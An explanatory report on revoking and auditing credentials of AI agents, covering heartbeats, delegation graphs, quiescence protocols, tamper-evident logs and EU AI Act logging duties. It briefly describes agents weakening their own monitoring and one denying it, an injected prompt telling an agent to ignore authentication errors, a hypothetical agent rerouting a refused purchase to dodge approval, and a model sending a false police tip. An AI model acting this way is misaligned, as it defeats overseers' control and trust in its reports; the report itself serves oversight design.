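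Even with a one-minute delay, a revoked agent making 100 calls a second could make 6,000 more calls. The epoch cannot be much shorter than a minute, because the parties' clocks may differ by seconds.

### When a revocation message gets lost

The employer could instead send every service a message as soon as it revoked an agent. But it would then have to know which services the agent used, which the employee wants to keep private. The message could also fail to take effect without the employer noticing.

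Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested such a failure with eight gateways, which are programs that decide whether to let an agent's calls through. Two servers received revocation messages, and each passed them on to four gateways. The researchers then cut the connection between one server and its gateways. That server confirmed that it had received and stored the revocation, so the sender's records showed a successful delivery. Its four gateways did not receive the revocation and let through 112 of the 225 test calls. The result was the same in all 30 repetitions and on a second set of machines. The proportion follows from how the researchers divided the calls between the servers, so it does not indicate how often such failures occur in practice.

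Another test used a live agent that ran on GPT-4.1 mini and chose each call after seeing the result of the last one. In 20 runs where the revocation reached the gateway, the agent made 31 calls after the revocation, and the gateway refused them all. In another 20 runs where the revocation did not reach the gateway, the agent made 344 calls after it. All of them went through, and 145 changed files or database records.

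If a revocation message is lost, the agent keeps its permission. It is safer to make the permission depend on a message that has to keep arriving, so that the permission ends if the message is lost. zkRevoke can provide this protection if services refuse to rely on an out-of-date blacklist. A very short message that is the same for every agent can also provide it, and can be sent more often with much less overhead.

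### How heartbeats work

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes such a message for groups of agents. A parent, typically the program that directs the group, sends a signed heartbeat every ten seconds, and the other agents can use their credentials only if they have a recent heartbeat. The operator cuts off the group by stopping the heartbeats. In the running example, the parent could be a small server run by the employer, with the 1,000 assistant agents as its children.

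To make a heartbeat, the parent first divides the current time by ten seconds and rounds down, which gives an epoch number. It hashes this number with its public key and signs the result. When an agent wants to use a service, the service sends it a random challenge. The agent signs the challenge together with the heartbeat's epoch number and signature, and sends everything back with its credential. The service then checks that:

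1. the heartbeat is no more than three epochs old according to the service's own clock;
2. the parent's signature on the heartbeat is valid;
3. the credential belongs to an agent of this parent;
4. the agent's own signature is valid.

For these checks, the service needs only a clock and the parent's public key, which it has saved in advance. It does not contact the parent or download a list.

The revocation delay is at most the maximum age of a heartbeat, plus the interval between heartbeats, plus the clock error. With Deochake's recommended settings and a clock error of one second, that is 30 + 10 + 1 = 41 seconds. The ten-second interval is included because the service counts whole epochs. Suppose the parent sends a heartbeat at second 100, the start of epoch 10, and the operator stops the parent immediately afterwards. The service accepts this heartbeat until the end of epoch 13, at second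 140. If the service's clock is one second slow, it accepts the heartbeat until second 141. A clock that was 30 seconds slow would extend the delay to 70 seconds.

The published algorithm rejects only heartbeats that are too old, while the software in Deochake's tests also rejected those dated in the future. Services need this second check because the design's optional stop signal is a heartbeat with the highest possible epoch number. Without the check, a revoked agent might be able to use the stop signal as a heartbeat that never becomes too old.

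### What happened after a shutdown

Deochake tested heartbeats with five agents that used GPT-4o mini and called tools continuously, then shut down the program directing them. With ordinary OAuth tokens, the agents made 175 more calls during the 44.7 seconds of observation, and the tokens remained valid for another 3,555 seconds. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. The test's settings allowed a delay of up to 20 seconds.

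Both groups made about four calls a second, so almost all of the difference comes from the delay. The comparison of 175 with 48 understates the benefit, because the observation ended long before the ordinary tokens expired. At the same rate, the agents could have made about 14,000 calls in an hour, compared with about 160 under the recommended 41-second limit.

In another test, an attacker's text told an agent to ignore all authentication errors and continue. When the only protection was a set of rules in the agent's own software, the agent made 20 more successful calls after revocation. With heartbeats, the agent still tried to continue, but the check refused all ten attempts. Heartbeats worked because they did not depend on the agent's cooperation.

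The drawback is that lost heartbeats can cut off a legitimate agent. Deochake simulated 100 agents over 100 epochs. Services wrongly refused 0.01 per cent of attempts when the network lost 1 per cent of heartbeats, 0.15 per cent when it lost 10 per cent, and 1.24 per cent when it lost 30 per cent. An agent has to miss four heartbeats in a row to lose access, so the expected rate at 10 per cent loss is only 0.01 per cent. Most of the excess probably comes from agents still waiting for their first heartbeat, which would matter less over a 90-day deployment. Sending each heartbeat by two routes reduced the rate to 0.01 per cent.

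These figures assume that the network loses each heartbeat independently of the others. If the employer's heartbeat server failed for more than about 40 seconds, services would refuse all 1,000 agents at once. The employer could give agents a few heartbeats in advance, but a revoked agent could use them too, and a reserve of three would let it act for up to 30 seconds longer.

### Fast revocation without watching the agent

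A service can check a heartbeat without telling the employer, so fast revocation doesn't require giving up privacy from the employer. As with short-lived credentials, the employer learns when an agent is about to spend only if the agent requests a heartbeat just before each purchase, which Deochake also allows. Sending heartbeats on a fixed schedule would avoid this loss of privacy and use only about 1.5 megabytes per agent per day, so there is little reason to accept it.

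A central checkpoint can stop a revoked agent even faster, but it monitors everything agents do. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a broker that sits between agents and the cloud systems they control. The broker fetches revocation updates every five seconds and rejects all requests if it can't get them. In tests, it began rejecting requests 2.6 seconds after revocation on average, and 5.2 seconds at most. It also signed a record of every decision, so an employer that used such a broker for its assistant agents would have a list of everything they bought.

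The table shows how many calls an agent could make under each method, leaving out the time needed to publish and download zkRevoke's lists.

| Method | Longest delay | Calls at 4 a second | Calls at 100 a second | What the employer learns from the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkRevoke, daily epochs | 24 hours | 345,600 | 8,640,000 | Nothing, if it cannot see who reads the list |
| zkRevoke, one-minute epochs | 1 minute | 240 | 6,000 | Nothing, if it cannot see who reads the list |
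| Heartbeats on a fixed schedule | 41 seconds | 164 | 4,100 | Only that the agent is running |
| Broker run by the employer | 5.2 seconds | 21 | 520 | Every action |
| Budget of 50 operations | No fixed time | 50 | 50 | When the agent needs a new budget |

These delays begin only when somebody revokes the agent. Deochake points out that the total exposure also includes the time it takes to notice a problem. If an agent starts making senseless bookings at noon and the employee sees the confirmations at six, the agent has had six hours to make bookings before the 41 seconds begin. For the assistant agents, a wallet that automatically stops unusual spending would probably prevent more damage than a faster heartbeat.

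### What heartbeats lack

Like zkRevoke, heartbeats provide unobservable verification, but they lack zkRevoke's other main properties. An agent can't give a clinic one presentation to check for a month, because the clinic needs a new heartbeat at each visit. The agent also can't let one service check for longer than another. Deochake does not aim for untraceability or prove it. An expired heartbeat reveals nothing about an agent's later status, but if the agent has its own heartbeat key and its heartbeats are public, any service that remembers the key can see when the heartbeats stop.

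The credential also includes the agent's fixed identifier and public key, which the service sees each time. A hotel and a clinic could use these to link their records, even for visits months apart. zkRevoke can prevent this when the checking periods do not overlap, if the agent also hides its other identifying details.

Revoking a single agent is also difficult, because all the parent's agents receive the same heartbeat. Deochake suggests that the parent stop sending heartbeats to that agent while continuing to send them to the rest. If an employer did this to an agent whose employee had resigned, the agent could still use a copy from any of the other 999. Some versions of the design have agents pass heartbeats to one another, which would make a copy easy to get.

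The employer could give each agent its own heartbeat key. Making 1,000 signatures would take only about 50 milliseconds of computing time in every ten seconds on Deochake's laptop-class machine. However, each key would identify its agent to every service, so the employee would lose some privacy.

Combining the two methods may work better, although neither paper tests this. The employer could use zkRevoke with hourly epochs to revoke individual agents and a shared heartbeat to stop all 1,000. Revocation after a resignation would then take effect within about an hour, and an emergency shutdown after a security flaw would take effect within 41 seconds. The shared heartbeat would identify only the employer, and every zkRevoke proof already does that by showing the employer's public key. If an independent relay published the heartbeats, a clinic could fetch them without asking the agent, so the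 agent would still need to share its zkRevoke presentation only once.

Even this would not stop a booking that the hotel had already accepted. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that work a service has accepted may no longer depend on the credential that started it.

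## Revoking sub-agents and work already under way

An assistant agent can delegate tasks to other agents. Suppose one employee's assistant uses a booking agent, hosted by the same provider, to arrange a trip. The events department's agent uses the same booking agent for conference hotels. The booking agent sends its payments through a payment agent at another company. When the employee resigns on day 20, the employer revokes the assistant's credential but may not know about the booking and payment agents.

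Revoking an agent's permissions may not affect its sub-agents at all. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how information gets lost when one agent delegates to another. A lead agent summarises the task and gives part of it to a sub-agent, which calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software it runs on but not the user. A hotel that receives this credential cannot connect it to the employee's assistant. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that sub-agents can keep running unnoticed after somebody shuts down the agent that launched them. It recommends passing the stop signal down to sub-agents, narrowing permissions at each step and checking authorisation again before every privileged action.

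zkRevoke has no procedure for passing authority on, but a hotel could ask for proof of the assistant's status as well as the booking agent's. The booking agent would forward the hotel's challenge to the assistant's wallet, which would answer with a presentation for that day. From the morning after the revocation, the wallet could not produce one that passed. The employer would not need to know that the booking agent existed, but the hotel would learn whose agent had hired it, and the assistant's wallet would have to be running whenever the booking agent made a purchase. Nobody seems to have tested this.

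### Stopping every descendant

An agent's credential stops working when the agent no longer receives short signed messages called heartbeats. Each agent sends heartbeats to its sub-agents, so the operator can stop the whole chain by shutting down the agent at the top, without needing a list of the agents below it.

Deochake tested this with 49 agents in four levels: one at the top, three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. After the top agent was shut down, all 48 others lost access within the 20-second limit. The slowest coordinator and the slowest worker each took 16.0 seconds, and the slowest sub-worker took 15.4, so the extra levels added no noticeable delay. In a smaller test with three levels, the lowest agent lost access after 8.16 seconds, slightly over the theoretical limit of 8.

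The published algorithm checks only the heartbeat of an agent's immediate parent. If services checked nothing else, a coordinator that ignored the shutdown could keep its workers running by continuing to send them heartbeats. Services therefore need to check every level, which fits Deochake's statement that the number of signatures to verify grows with the depth of the hierarchy. A service that checks them all sees the key of every agent above the one it is dealing with but nothing about other branches, and the employer doesn't have to see any of this.

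This design gives each agent only one parent, so it does not suit the booking agent well. The booking agent would need one credential from the assistant and another from the events department's agent. Stopping the assistant's heartbeats would disable the first credential and leave the second working. The booking agent could then keep booking the conference hotels, as it should, but it could also use the second credential to finish booking the former employee's trip.

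Each parent also calculates its children's signing keys from its own keys. This is convenient when one company runs all the agents, but an outside payment company would probably not want to sign with a key that its customer's agent could calculate.

### Cutting one delegation

A more precise method is to withdraw a single delegation and work out which agents depended on it. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat agents as points in a graph and delegations as arrows between them, which they call edges. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken path of valid delegations leads to it from a trusted starting point, here the employer. The agents that should lose authority when somebody withdraws a delegation e are:

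T(e, G) = reach(G) − reach(G without e)

G is the whole graph, and reach(G) is the set of agents that at least one valid path leads to. The rule compares this set before and after removing the delegation e. Any agent that drops out of the set depended on e, because every valid path to it used e.

In the example, the employer authorises the assistant and the events agent, both of them authorise the booking agent, and the booking agent authorises the payment agent. The table compares VERA's rule with a simple cascade, which revokes everything downstream.

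| Withdrawn delegation | Who loses authority under VERA | Who loses authority under a cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Employer → assistant | Assistant | Assistant, booking agent, payment agent |
| Assistant → booking agent | Nobody | Booking agent, payment agent |
| Events agent → booking agent | Nobody | Booking agent, payment agent |
| Both delegations to the booking agent | Booking agent, payment agent | Booking agent, payment agent |
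| Booking agent → payment agent | Payment agent | Payment agent |

After the resignation, a cascade would interrupt the events department's conference bookings, while VERA would revoke only the assistant. If the events department had never used the booking agent, both the booking agent and the payment agent should lose their authority. But a cascade confined to the provider's own systems would stop only the booking agent, because the payment agent belongs to another company.

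The fourth row shows how software that handles revocations one at a time can fail. Withdrawing either delegation to the booking agent alone revokes no agents, so combining the two separate results would also revoke none, even though withdrawing both leaves no valid path. In random graphs with many shared agents, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21 per cent of nearly 40,000 sampled combinations. An employer that cancelled many delegations at once after a security flaw would run this risk.

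Liu, Yu and Jiang also replayed workflows built with LangGraph, a software framework for AI agents. Across 1,960 test withdrawals, the cascade gave the exact answer in 36 per cent of cases, and a cascade that stopped at the organisation's boundary did so in 49 per cent. VERA's rule was right every time because the test used that rule to define the right answer. A more informative result is that 13 of the 25 workflow set-ups contained an agent with more than one parent. Shared agents may therefore be common enough to matter, although the researchers chose the workflows themselves. VERA's rule doesn't suit permissions that need two approvals, since it treats any one surviving path as sufficient.

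VERA lets a service check the result without asking a central authority, but the service must see a lot of information. It receives a signed roster of every agent that had the relevant permission, a path of signed delegations for each agent that keeps its authority, and a complete list of the delegations accepted by each agent that loses it. The roster prevents a dishonest party from leaving out an agent undetected. In graphs of 200 to 2,000 agents, these proofs were 65 to 69 per cent as large as the full signed graph.

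A hotel checking one resignation would therefore learn about many of the employer's other agents and who had hired them. If one assistant had hired an agent that handles only psychiatric appointments, that entry would reveal almost as much as the appointment. Separate rosters for travel and medical permissions would help, but the clinics would still see the medical roster. VERA measures this disclosure but does not try to prevent it.

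### Closing work that services have already accepted

VERA determines that the booking agent keeps its authority, but doesn't determine which of its jobs should continue. Suppose this agent reserves a hotel room for the employee at 15:00 on day 20 and queues a job to pay for it at 17:00. At 16:00 the employer revokes the assistant's credential, the provider confirms that it has cancelled the task, and the assistant's program exits. The queued job still pays for the room at 17:00 because it never checks the assistant's credential.

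Zhu and Wang propose a stricter test of whether a revocation is complete, which they call root-scoped authorization quiescence. The root is the original grant, in this case the employer's permission for the assistant. The revocation is complete only when nothing can happen any more on the strength of that grant. Their protocol works as follows:

1. The employer retires the grant, so that nobody can derive new permissions from it. At the same moment, the protocol freezes a list of the systems that might still act on the grant and of the messages already sent between them.
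2. Each system that can carry out a protected action sets up a fence, a lasting rule that refuses anything relying on the retired grant.
3. Each system accounts for what it already holds, including credentials, sub-tasks, queued jobs, timers and reservations. It closes each item, proves that it had accepted the item before the fence went up, or moves the item to another valid grant.
4. A coordinator matches every message sent with a record that the recipient accepted it, refused it or let it expire.

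The last step is necessary because the booking agent and the payment agent could both correctly report that they had no work outstanding while a payment order was in transit between them.

The booking agent can move a job to the events department's grant only if that grant alone permits exactly the same operation and the job passes a fresh authorisation check. The agent could still book a conference hotel that both grants covered, but not the employee's own trip. A purchase that had needed both grants from the start would have to stop.

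The protocol has three possible verdicts. "Quiescent" means that every item and message has a satisfactory record. "Not quiescent" means that someone has found work that can still take effect. "Indeterminate" means that evidence is missing or contradictory, and waiting alone can't change this verdict to "quiescent". A "quiescent" verdict doesn't mean that completed work has been undone. If the hotel had accepted the payment at 15:30, the employer would still need to ask for a refund.

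Zhu and Wang tested 17 cases on one machine, without any outside services. In five of them, a worker process had already scheduled an action before the intervention, and they compared ways to stop it. Cancelling the task didn't stop the action, even though the worker confirmed the cancellation. Retiring the grant worked only when the system carrying out the action had a fence. That system then refused the action, including after a restart. The tests support the design's logic, but they don't show that real hotels or payment companies would install fences and issue receipts.

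That is a serious obstacle for the assistant agents, which deal with many unrelated sellers. If even one hotel offers no way to check for outstanding work, the verdict is indeterminate, so the employer would probably see that result often. The protocol also requires a complete list of the systems that the agent's work could reach. Receipts can contain hashes instead of the details of each operation, but the coordinator still has to know that a particular clinic is on the list. If the employer were the coordinator, it would learn what the employee wanted to keep private.

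Revoking an agent that can copy itself also requires a record of its descendants. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a budget of 100 units that creates two successors, which can spend 200 between them if each inherits the full budget. The paper proposes dividing the budget between the copies and recording each one's ancestry, so that revoking an ancestor also cuts off copies that are offline at the time or start later. This works only if the ancestry record is complete.

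### Checking that gateways obey

A fence is useful only if the revocation reaches the program that enforces it. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu and colleagues report an experiment on 16 cloud machines in which a server confirmed a revocation that its four gateways had not received. The gateways let through 112 calls, each of which created a new file or database row. The researchers counted these directly instead of relying on the gateways' reports. Once they restored the connection, the gateways refused all 225 calls. A smaller test with different access-control software also let through 112 calls.

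They divide a revocation into six stages:

- C0: the issuer records the revocation.
- C1: the sender queues a message about it.
- C2: the recipient's server acknowledges the message.
- C3: that server stores it.
- C4: every gateway installs the refusal and returns a receipt.
- C5: no forbidden action takes effect during a set observation period.

Software that stops at C3 cannot reliably determine whether a revocation worked, because the records up to that point look the same whether every gateway then refuses the agent or one misses the message and lets it act. Liu and colleagues therefore count a revocation as complete only if the evidence covers C0, C4 and C5 for every gateway on a list fixed in advance.

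Their monitoring program applies this definition, and a late receipt can't erase a violation the program has already recorded. In eight test cases, only one of which was a completed revocation, treating C3 as completion gave seven false successes. Treating C4 as completion still gave five, because the gateways' receipts did not rule out that an action had taken effect or that evidence was missing. The full monitor made no mistakes, which confirms that the program follows its definition, although the researchers constructed the cases themselves.

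The monitor's results don't cover gateways missing from its list or calls made after the observation period. The information it exposes depends on where the gateways are. If every call went through eight gateways at the provider, the list would contain those eight and no clinics. But to confirm C5, the monitor also needs data on which calls the agents attempted and whether anything happened as a result, so its operator would see much of what the agents did during the observation period.

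### Credentials that hide the chain

Delegatable anonymous credentials let a holder pass on part of its authority. The final holder can then prove where that authority originated without revealing who passed it along. In most earlier schemes of this kind, the final holder receives information about the whole delegation chain. In *PCC*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) hide the chain from the final holder too.

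Their method, proof-carrying credentials, replaces the chain with a single proof that every delegation updates. When the booking agent authorises the payment agent, it makes a new proof that the previous one was valid, that it has signed the delegation and that it is passing on no more authority than it has. The payment agent keeps only the new proof and its own details. The scheme doesn't hide the immediate delegation, so the payment agent can identify the booking agent, but it cannot tell from the credential whether the authority came through an employee's assistant or the events department. The proof shows a service only that the authority goes back to the employer and covers the purchase.

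The proof stays the same size however long the chain is. In tests with chains of up to 16 steps, one version produced 7.3-kilobyte proofs that took about 36 milliseconds to verify, and each delegation took between 4.4 and 4.8 seconds. A version designed to resist quantum computers produced 158-kilobyte proofs, but each delegation took about one second. Either would be fast enough for an agent that arranges a few trips a day.

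PCC does not yet allow selective revocation, which Wang and colleagues leave to future work. If services stopped accepting the employer's root key, every agent below it would lose its authority, including those of the other 999 employees. Revoking only the resigned employee's assistant is difficult because the payment agent's proof shows only that the chain was valid when the booking agent made it. To show that the chain is still valid on day 21, the payment agent would need current information about the assistant, but the scheme hides the assistant's existence from it.

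Wang and colleagues list one earlier scheme, FDAAC-CR from 2025, with "chainable revocation" in its title. According to their comparison, its final holders can still learn about the chain, and its presentations grow with the number of steps.

Combining PCC with zkRevoke might help, though nobody appears to have built this. Each agent that delegates could calculate its own revocation tokens for the coming days, prove that they are correct and pass them on inside the credential. A service would check all the tokens against published blacklists and refuse the payment agent if any appeared there. Every presentation could contain the same number of tokens, with dummies in the unused places, to hide the length of the chain. But if the assistant passed the same tokens to several agents, services could link those agents' purchases, so the assistant would need a separate seed for each agent it hired.

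### How much somebody has to know

A more precise and complete revocation requires more knowledge of what the agent started. The employer can stop every agent below the revoked agent without a list of them. But sparing the conference bookings requires knowing that the events department uses the same booking agent, and stopping the 17:00 payment requires knowing that it is pending.

The provider could keep the graph instead of the employer, since it hosts both the assistant and the booking agent and already knows most of the chain. It could work out which agents lose authority, coordinate the closing of outstanding work and send the employer only the verdict. Services would then have to trust the provider's calculation instead of checking VERA's proofs themselves, and the payment company would have to account for its own queue. The arrangement would be hardest to maintain when the verdict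 was "indeterminate", because an employer with money still at risk would want to know which booking was outstanding, and the answer could reveal an appointment at a clinic.

Giving hired agents narrower permissions from the start would help. For a single trip, the assistant could authorise the booking agent for one hour, with enough money for that trip and no right to hire anyone except the payment agent. Most of these permissions would expire long before anybody needed to revoke them, and nobody would have to trace them afterwards. However, the payment agent must check the permission when a job runs, not only when the job enters the queue. Otherwise the 17:00 payment would still go through, even though the booking agent's permission had expired at 16:00.

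## What an audit of an agent needs on record

Revoking an agent's credential prevents further purchases but doesn't explain those it has already made. In the dispute over the 3,000-euro hotel stay, an auditor would have to reconstruct the booking from records, decide whether it broke a rule and establish who was responsible. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls a system auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence to do this. An agent that followed every rule would still be unauditable if it left no evidence of having done so.

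### Five conditions for a verdict

Nian and colleagues write the result of an audit as a verdict with five parts:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

A verdict consists of the action s, its context c, the ruling ν (either "comply" or "violate"), the person or component responsible r, and the protection of the evidence against tampering σ. Each part depends on a different condition, and a system that fails any of these conditions can't support a complete and trustworthy verdict.

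To fill in s, the auditor must be able to recover the action. A log entry showing only that the agent called the hotel's booking system doesn't show which room the agent booked or at what price. Nian and colleagues therefore measure how many of the relevant actions appear in the record and, separately, how many of the required details are kept for each. They expect a record only of steps that rules apply to, such as payments, database queries, approvals and delegations, not of everything the model computed.

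The record must also cover the whole run, including failed attempts. Suppose the wallet refused the hotel booking because the employee hadn't approved it, and the agent resubmitted it as a conference deposit, which needed no approval. A log of only successful purchases would show an ordinary payment, but the full sequence would look like an attempt to get around a rule. OpenAI applies a similar idea to live monitoring, using a system that reviews an agent's whole course of action for signs that it is bypassing a restriction.

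If a log contains no approval for a booking, it is hard to tell whether nobody approved it or nobody recorded the approval. Explicit entries at the start and end of each phase might resolve this, but Nian and colleagues treat it as an open problem.

The ruling requires a policy that software can check against the record. Software can check a rule such as "non-refundable purchases above 500 euros need the employee's approval", but not "spend sensibly". Nian and colleagues limit their framework to rules that a machine can check.

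Responsibility for an action is often harder to establish than the action itself. If the assistant hired a booking agent, which used a payment agent, the hotel's record may name only the payment agent. The auditor needs the whole chain back to the employee or the employer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* adds that a person should be able to contest what an agent did with their authority, and finds few documented deployments that offer this along with traceability and firm limits. In the hotel dispute, the employee may have to pay the money back, and would therefore also need to see the relevant records.

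The evidence must be intact. Nian and colleagues rank protection against tampering on a scale from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries, but they are not linked cryptographically. At level 2, each entry contains a hash of the one before, so altering an old entry breaks every later link. At level 3, digital signatures let an outsider check the record without relying on the system that produced it.

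Even level 3 might not settle the hotel dispute. If the host holds the signing key, it could rewrite the log and sign it again before anyone else saw the original. The signature would show who produced the record, but the employer would still have to trust the host to have recorded events truthfully.

Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a constraint on how people collect and keep evidence, not as a sixth condition. Private revocation prevents the employer from seeing each status check, so evidence for an audit has to come from other sources.

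### How one missing field can block a verdict

Checking a rule against a record has three possible outcomes: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell. Nian and colleagues prove that a rule is undecidable from a record if at least one field the rule requires is missing from all the steps in the run whose records could help decide it.

They admit that this isn't a deep result, since it follows almost directly from calling a field "required". But its practical consequence is easy to overlook. Suppose the employer allows each agent to spend at most 5,000 euros over the 90 days. An agent makes 450 purchases, and the log records the time, the seller and the words "payment accepted" for each, but no prices. Nobody can tell from this log whether the agent kept within its limit. Adding the price to each entry would show whether it did, but even ten times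 as many entries without prices would not.

If only one price is missing, the proposition no longer applies. Leaving refunds aside, if the other 449 purchases add up to 5,200 euros, the agent broke the limit whatever the missing one cost. If they add up to 4,900 euros, the agent broke the limit only if the missing price was more than 100 euros.

The missing information can come from outside the agent's log. In the running example, the employer receives a total for each employee. That total is enough to check the 5,000-euro limit without identifying any clinic, but other rules require more detail.

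| Rule | What the record must contain | Is a 90-day total enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Spend at most 5,000 euros in 90 days | Every price, or a reliable total | Yes |
| Get approval for non-refundable purchases above 500 euros | Price, refund terms, who approved and when | No |
| Buy only travel, courses and covered medical appointments | The kind of purchase | No |
| Buy nothing after the permission ends | When the agent bought and when its permission ended | No |

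None of these rules requires the name of a clinic or the reason for an appointment. An employer that writes its rules first can therefore leave those details out of the log, and Nian and colleagues list such "policy-scoped" records among the ways to make auditing less intrusive. But if the agent labels each purchase, an auditor who suspects that a "medical appointment" was really a spa weekend will want evidence from the seller.

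The fields to log also have to be chosen before something goes wrong. If the refund terms of the hotel stay weren't logged, the auditor can ask the hotel for them but won't find them in the agent's own record.

### The cost of recording

If software records an action before it happens, it can also block the action and keep a record of the blocked attempt. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that intercepts a model's tool calls before they run. It searches each call for signs of danger and checks it against the operator's rules, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Aegis keeps a signed, hash-chained record of the full call, its output and the decision.

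Over 1,000 consecutive calls, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. One call in a hundred took longer than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so someone booking a hotel would not notice the delay.

False alarms would probably be a greater nuisance. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set but wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, 1,000 agents making 5,000 purchases a day between them would trigger about 60 false alarms, even if each purchase took only one call. Aegis also records the program that made a call more reliably than the chain of agents behind it, so its records would only partly show who was responsible.

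The evidence comes from tools that Nian and colleagues built, and they have not yet fully audited a working system. They surveyed existing approaches and found none that met all five conditions and only two that protected records against tampering. They also scanned six well-known open-source agent projects and found 617 security weaknesses, 269 of them critical. The scan did not measure the quality of the projects' logs, but a tool that accepts whatever a model sends it is a poor source of evidence for an audit.

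Most of the 8.3 milliseconds probably goes on checking the call and passing it between programs. Writing the record is much quicker. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured a median of about 48 microseconds per event for a system that only records. Each event has eight fields:

- the action that the model proposed
- the rules that the software checked, and the result
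- any human approval
- the command that actually ran
- what changed as a result
- the documents and tool outputs that the agent had relied on
- the versions of the software involved
- who delegated the task

Recording proposal, execution and effect separately would help in the hotel dispute. If the model asked for a room at 300 euros and faulty software sent 3,000, the log would show that the mistake happened after the model's choice. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's reasoning because it varies between models, it may contain private information, and the model's developer may forbid customers to log it.

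Fixed fields also make a long log easier to search. In tests on artificial incidents, a search by field returned only relevant entries. In an ordinary text search for decisions by a safety rule, only 1.3 per cent of the results were relevant, and in one for delegations, 7.7 per cent were.

To stop a host from rewriting its own log, the recorder combines each batch of, say, 100 events into a 32-byte fingerprint and publishes it on a blockchain. If the host changes an earlier event, the fingerprint will no longer match the published one. In the tests, the system detected every attempt to edit, delete or reorder entries, or to show different versions of the log to different people.

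Recording the employer's 450,000 purchases over the 90 days would cost about 10 dollars at 2.30 US dollars per 100,000 events, if each purchase counted as one event, and would add roughly 230 megabytes of data. Pooling the agents' entries would matter more than the price, because a single agent that made five purchases a day would need 20 days to fill a batch of 100, and nothing outside the host would protect its entries until then. All 1,000 agents together would fill a batch about every 29 minutes.

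Bindschaedler and colleagues say their system protects the events that reach the recorder but doesn't guarantee that every event reaches it. They also say that once an intruder controls the host, new entries may be false, although the published fingerprints still protect the old ones.

### What two incidents in 2026 required

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring, and that one of them had then denied it. An investigator who relied on that agent's account would have reached the wrong conclusion, and a log the agent could switch off would have been little more reliable. The recorder therefore has to run somewhere the agent can't reach.

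A hash chain can expose a deleted entry, but not an action that was never recorded. To find unrecorded actions, somebody has to compare the log with an independent source, such as the records of the services the agent used. It would also help if the recorder added a routine entry every few minutes, so that a long gap would be a warning. The gap wouldn't show what happened, but an investigator would know which hours to ask about.

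The other case shows why records must outlast the time it takes to notice a problem. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's Claude models sent a false tip to the police, and it took two months for anyone to detect and report it. If a company in that position deleted its logs after 30 days, they would be gone before anybody knew to look for them. The police would still have the tip, but it wouldn't show which instruction or misunderstanding led the model to send it.

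Similarly, if the employer looked only at a quarterly total, they might not notice a hotel booking from day 3 until after day 90.

### Letting each party keep its own record

*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) assumes that an auditor shouldn't have to trust the agent. It is an individual draft submitted to the IETF in May 2026 and due to expire on 19 November, so it is a proposal, not an agreed standard. In its design, the user's software, the agent and the service each record their own part of an exchange. A hotel, for example, would record the request it received, even if the agent claims to have sent something different.

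One proposal includes four types of record. An interaction record contains what the user asked for or approved, and an action record contains each of the agent's actions, captured at the point where it took effect. A delegation record shows who passed authority to whom and within what limits. An authorisation transition record lists every change in a permission, including revocation and expiry, so that an auditor can work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment.

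Suppose the employer revoked the agent's credential at 16:00 on day 20 and the agent booked the hotel at 18:00. If the revocation list is updated only once a day, the hotel could have checked it properly and still accepted the booking. To judge whether anyone was at fault, the auditor would need the time of the revocation, the time of the booking and the version of the list that the hotel checked. If the log showed only the credential's current status, the hotel would look careless even if it had checked the latest list available.

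A shared identifier links the different parties' records, so an auditor can follow the hotel stay from the employee's request to the payment. But it would also let a hotel and a clinic discover that they had dealt with the same agent. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting the identifier so that only chosen auditors can read it, or using a different one for each service. They also treat the store of records as a separate role from the agent, because outsiders don't have to accept an agent's own records as proof. One company may fill both roles, but the recorder could then collude with the agent, so the draft calls for either an independent recorder or registering the records in a log that nobody can later deny.

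The design does not handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or collusion among all the parties. The employer is more likely to face the first problem, such as a hotel that won't keep records. The employer could make record-keeping a condition of payment, though a small clinic might then prefer to turn the agent away.

When records are missing, an auditor may still be able to recover something from what the agents wrote. Nian and colleagues describe a method that uses a secret key to slightly bias a model's choice of words, so that an auditor with the key can later tell which agent wrote which passage. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82 to 87 per cent of the text units correctly. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, the figure fell to between 21 and 24 per cent, compared with at most about 4 per cent for other methods. The method might indicate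 which agent drafted the message to the hotel, but it couldn't repair an altered log or show whether the price broke a rule.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act will make logs compulsory for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and major changes, or to monitoring the system after its release and in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. It does not specify what logs from other systems must contain, so a log could satisfy Article 12 and still lack information that an auditor needs, such as a price.

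Two further articles deal with keeping the logs. activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, a law firm's copy of the text, covers providers, the Act's term for companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market. The European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers, such as the employer. Both must keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control".

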